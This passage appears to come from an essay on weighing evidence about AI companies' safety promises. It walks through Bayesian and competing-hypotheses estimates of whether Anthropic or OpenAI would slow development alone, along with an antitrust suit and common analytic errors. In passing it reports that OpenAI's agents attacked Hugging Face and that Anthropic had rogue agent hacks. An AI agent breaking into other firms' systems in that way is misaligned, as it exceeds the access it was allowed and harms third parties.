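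Several explanations fit the published timeline. The staff on call may not have understood what they were looking at, or they may have understood it and thought the test was worth the risk. They may also have felt pressure to finish, which would fit the House Democrats' account that executives wanted testing to move fast. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and it has promised clearer rules on who can stop a test.

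Better terms would help with some of this. An investigator who could interview the on-call staff and read their messages from June 27 could probably find out what they had understood. Learning why executives set the priorities they did would be much harder, because test logs don't record that. OpenAI's decision to keep its largest planned training run on hold is better evidence of what its leaders concluded. Even an embedded evaluator with an employee's access probably wouldn't see what Altman and Brockman write to each other, since most employees can't.

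## Putting the sources together

No single kind of source is complete, so deciding whether to believe a particular statement requires combining several. An easy mistake is to collect only evidence that fits the conclusion one started with. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem with foreign governments, and some of their methods can be applied to companies.

### Six steps

1. Write down the exact claim and decide whether it is a description, a promise, a forecast or a belief. This settles whether to test mainly for accuracy, sincerity or follow-through.
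2. List the rival hypotheses, including one that is kind to the company and one that isn't. Give each a rough probability before looking at the new evidence.
3. Grade each source for reliability and each item for credibility. NATO intelligence staff use letters from A to F for the source and numbers from 1 to 6 for the item, because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can hand over a genuine document.
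4. Estimate how probable each item would be if each hypothesis were true.
5. Trace each item to its origin, and count items that share an origin only once.
6. Write down in advance what evidence would change the conclusion.

The fourth step extends the likelihood ratio to more than two hypotheses. Each hypothesis gets a weight:

weight = starting probability × probability of item 1 × probability of item 2 × …

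A hypothesis's final probability is its weight divided by the total of all the weights. The less we trust an item, based on its grade, the closer its probabilities under the different hypotheses should be. An item we don't trust at all should have the same probability under every hypothesis.

### Does a structured method help?

Several of these steps come from analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, checking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them doesn't help to choose between them, just as a fever shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. Heuer told analysts to favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against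 it, which is often not the one with the most evidence for it.

Researchers have tested the method several times, with disappointing results. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave a complex case to professionals, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. The method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among those without intelligence experience. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task with known correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method skipped some steps. There was mixed evidence that the method reduced their confirmation bias, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

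A 2018 paper by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts using the method were better at recognising which information was useful, but the untrained group's final estimates were slightly more accurate. Both papers seem to describe the same 50 analysts, so they should count as one experiment. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent with one another and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61%.

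Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2020) also tested a method, similar to the six steps above, that takes people through Bayes' rule piece by piece. It did not make them more accurate either, or help them handle items of evidence that depended on each other.

There is little reason to think that filling in a table makes anyone a better judge of AI companies. The table is still useful because other people can see which assumptions produced the answer and change any number they disagree with. It is also worth having several people fill it in separately and averaging their results.

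### Will Anthropic slow down for safety?

Amodei's listing-day promise to pace training and deployment is hard to test as it stands. A more answerable question is what Anthropic would do if slowing down meant falling behind a main rival. There are three hypotheses:

- It would slow alone (10%).
- It would slow only if its rivals did too (50%).
- It would not slow in any case that cost it much (40%).

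The starting percentages are rough guesses based on Anthropic's record before July 2026. The company had risked a great deal in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it had also dropped its pledge to pause, and few companies in any industry voluntarily give up a lead.

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the full text and Anthropic's endorsement, which confirms that its chief executive signed. The letter is therefore well documented.

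Signing committed Amodei to very little, because the letter asks somebody else to prepare for a slowdown that might never happen. A company willing to slow, alone or with others, would very probably sign (probability 0.9). A company with no intention of slowing would commit itself to just as little by signing, but it might worry about encouraging regulation, so it is less likely to sign (0.6).

Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 for thezvi, concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but that any slowdown had to be industry-wide. This is his paraphrase, so it needs checking against the company's other statements. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) found the same division in Amodei's September 12 essay, where admitting evaluators was the only step that didn't depend on anyone else. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic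 Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said in February that promises to act alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These sources make it more likely that Mowshowitz read the S-1 prospectus correctly, but the calculation doesn't count them separately because the same few leaders were repeating one position. It counts the S-1 because a false statement there carries a legal penalty. A company ready to slow down alone would probably not tell investors that slowing must be industry-wide, although its lawyers might prefer that to an open-ended promise (0.2). A company that would slow down only with its rivals would likely say so (0.8). A company that doesn't want to slow down could also take this position, since the condition may never be met (0.6).

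On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

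Anthropic delayed without waiting for its rivals, so the delay favours the hypothesis that the company would slow down alone (0.7, against 0.3 and 0.2 for the other hypotheses). But six weeks is short enough that Anthropic may not fall behind anyone.

| Item | Would slow alone | Only if rivals do | Not if it costs much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Amodei signs the letter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
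| S-1 wants industry-wide pacing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Training run delayed to January | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weight | 0.0126 | 0.108 | 0.0288 |
| Final probability | 8% | 72% | 19% |

The letter first moves the three estimates to about 12%, 58% and 31%. The S-1 then moves them to 3%, 69% and 28%, and the delay moves them to the final figures. All the inputs are illustrative, so the 72% is not a measurement.

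### Which inputs matter

The delay is the most doubtful item. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a software engineer who is very critical of Anthropic, points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It also notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before the company listed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), published a week after the essay, cited three sources who said the company was weighing a release to counter OpenAI's momentum.

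Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence about whether the delay cost the company anything. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI, a firm that compiles share indexes, was adding it.

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic had already disclosed in its October S-1 that it put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. The two announcements almost certainly concern the same delay. The S-1 disclosure makes the delay more credible, since the company would have risked lawsuits by inventing it. It also suggests a commercial motive, because a stolen model would be a disaster for the business whether or not its leaders worried about humanity.

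The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs. Rounding means that some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Change to the calculation | Would slow alone | Only if rivals do | Not if it costs much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 72% | 19% |
| Treat the delay as uninformative | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| Half-trust the delay (0.55, 0.35, 0.30) | 6% | 70% | 24% |
| Count the delay twice | 19% | 69% | 12% |
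| Leave out the letter | 8% | 66% | 26% |
| Leave out the S-1 | 26% | 55% | 20% |
| Start all three hypotheses level | 30% | 52% | 17% |

The letter got a lot of attention but hardly affects the estimate that Anthropic would slow alone, which depends mostly on the starting probability and the S-1. The starting probability was 10% partly because Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, a decision it made in February and justified with much the same argument about competitors as in the S-1. The starting probability therefore already reflects part of the evidence in the S-1, and a careful reader might settle on a figure between 8% and 26%.

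The hypothesis that Anthropic would slow only with its rivals leads in every row, but its lead over the least flattering hypothesis deserves some suspicion because the letter, the S-1 and the delay are all things Anthropic wanted people to see. A leaked document fits the leading hypothesis less well. According to techtrenches.dev, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI risk.

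Six weeks later, Amodei's essay appeared, in which he called for limits on models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and for a federal law that lets states go further. Two days after the leak, an Anthropic policy lead had said the company would revise the language on state rules, so the essay may reflect a real change of position. A company that wanted binding limits on everyone would have little reason to start with such a weak draft, unless it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger.

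Some events would change the estimate a lot. Suppose a rival releases a clearly better model in January and Anthropic still extends its delay. If the chance of that is 0.5 for a company that would slow alone, 0.1 for one that would slow only if its rivals did, and 0.02 for one that wouldn't give up much to slow down, the estimate that Anthropic would slow alone rises from 8% to about 36%. If Congress proposed a strict speed limit for every developer and Anthropic lobbied against it, the estimate that Anthropic wouldn't give up much to slow down would rise most.

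Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Until Anthropic names a test result or event that would make it stop, outsiders can't conclude anything from the fact that it hasn't stopped.

### The same question for OpenAI

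OpenAI also endorsed the letter, but said the need to slow would come "at some point in the future". Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, signed the letter. Altman went a little further in a podcast that month, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Like Amodei's signature, these statements required the speakers to give up almost nothing.

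OpenAI's conduct is stronger evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks and reportedly kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. But its agents had just broken into another firm and it could expect lawsuits and investigations, so even a company with no interest in slowing down might have done the same. The same caveat applies to Anthropic, which paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that such "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were a good first step but that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

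KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. This decision is easier to check than the hold on the large training run, because customers can see whether a product is on sale but outsiders can't see whether a training run has begun. If outsiders could also verify the hold, and it lasted while Anthropic and Google trained bigger models, it would be the best available evidence that OpenAI would slow down alone.

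Altman's remarks on joint safety work are harder to interpret. When Amodei asked the government for legal protection so that competitors could talk, Altman replied on X that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin the work" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The work he meant was giving the public confidence in AI safety, which OpenAI could do with outside evaluators and without slowing its training. His reply is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that OpenAI would act before its rivals.

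OpenAI too seems more likely to slow with its rivals than alone. The case that it wouldn't make any real sacrifice to slow down is somewhat stronger than for Anthropic, because OpenAI's main pauses followed an attack or a revolt among its researchers, while Amodei says Anthropic's latest delay followed neither. That difference rests on Amodei's word. OpenAI also has no public prospectus yet, so one of the two kinds of evidence that mattered most for Anthropic is missing.

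### The antitrust lawsuit

Both companies say they want the industry to slow together, but US law makes that difficult. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the agreement began with the July letter and largely took shape on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's essay within hours. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

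The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law forbids rivals to agree that competition is "too dangerous". So antitrust law may excuse Anthropic or OpenAI for not agreeing to a joint slowdown, but not for failing to slow down alone.

The lawsuit makes the two leading hypotheses harder to tell apart, because outsiders would see no joint slowdown whether the companies never wanted one or their lawyers forbade them to discuss it. Amodei has requested a "narrow waiver" covering safety talks. A company that sincerely wanted to coordinate would ask for one, but so might a company that expected a refusal and wanted an excuse. President Trump has since rejected the idea of a slowdown.

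Legal risk also distorts the wording of public statements. When a company publicly offers to hold back if its competitors do the same, US regulators sometimes treat the offer as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, over remarks on an earnings call. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to cut a specific offer to match a rival's delay, which would be the most informative sentence here. Vague language about pacing is weaker evidence of insincerity if it was used after September 18 than if it was used in July.

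However, the case could eventually produce better evidence than any essay. If the judge lets it go ahead, the plaintiffs could use discovery to request the companies' messages to each other and internal messages about what each planned to do if the others did nothing. The companies would also have an odd incentive to show that they never slowed down, because that is the simplest answer to the claim that they agreed to.

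### Common errors

Heuer's method was meant to prevent confirmation bias, and the January delay shows how that bias works. An admirer of Anthropic sees the company giving up six weeks for safety, and a critic sees a publicity exercise by a newly listed company. Both can fit the delay into what they already thought, so neither learns anything from it. The remedy is for each to estimate how probable the delay would be if the other side were right. The critic has to estimate how often a company that cares only about money would move over 100 staff off its main work, and the admirer has to estimate how often such a company would protect its weights from thieves.

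It is easy to count one leak several times because news outlets republish each other's stories. Several other publications repeated The Wall Street Journal's account of why OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and a reader who found it in four places might have felt more certain than a single source justified. The same can happen with official disclosures. NDTV's story and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) appeared weeks apart but report the same sentence from a prospectus. In the worked example, counting that delay as two pieces of evidence more than doubled the probability that Anthropic would slow alone. Most news stories name their source in the first few paragraphs, so avoiding this error takes only a few minutes.

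One executive's statements also don't necessarily represent the whole company. Amodei signed the July letter, as did about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, by a rough count that thezvi quotes. Nobody knows what the other employees think. Researchers have unusual power over their employers because rivals compete so hard to hire them. According to IBTimes' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), some have used this power to push executives towards stronger safety measures. The halted Astra rollout suggests that such pressure can work, and someone who had studied only Altman's interviews would probably not have predicted the halt.

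The last error is to mistake cynicism for rigour. *Same Song, New Ticker* lists the dates on which Anthropic's leaders warned about AI this year and finds a product launch or a financing event near each one. "I cannot prove anyone timed them, and I do not need to," the post continues. But it does need to show that the pattern would be unlikely if nobody had timed the warnings. Suppose a company has a launch or a financing event every 24 days. Then 21 of every 24 days fall within ten days of one, so about 88% of warnings issued at random would look suspicious.

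The idea that the warnings are marketing is a hypothesis, and readers should consider it less likely when the evidence goes against it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto took a more useful approach to Amodei's September essay. He noted that some readers thought it was a ploy ahead of the share sale, then took Amodei's worries at face value and looked for weaknesses in the plan.
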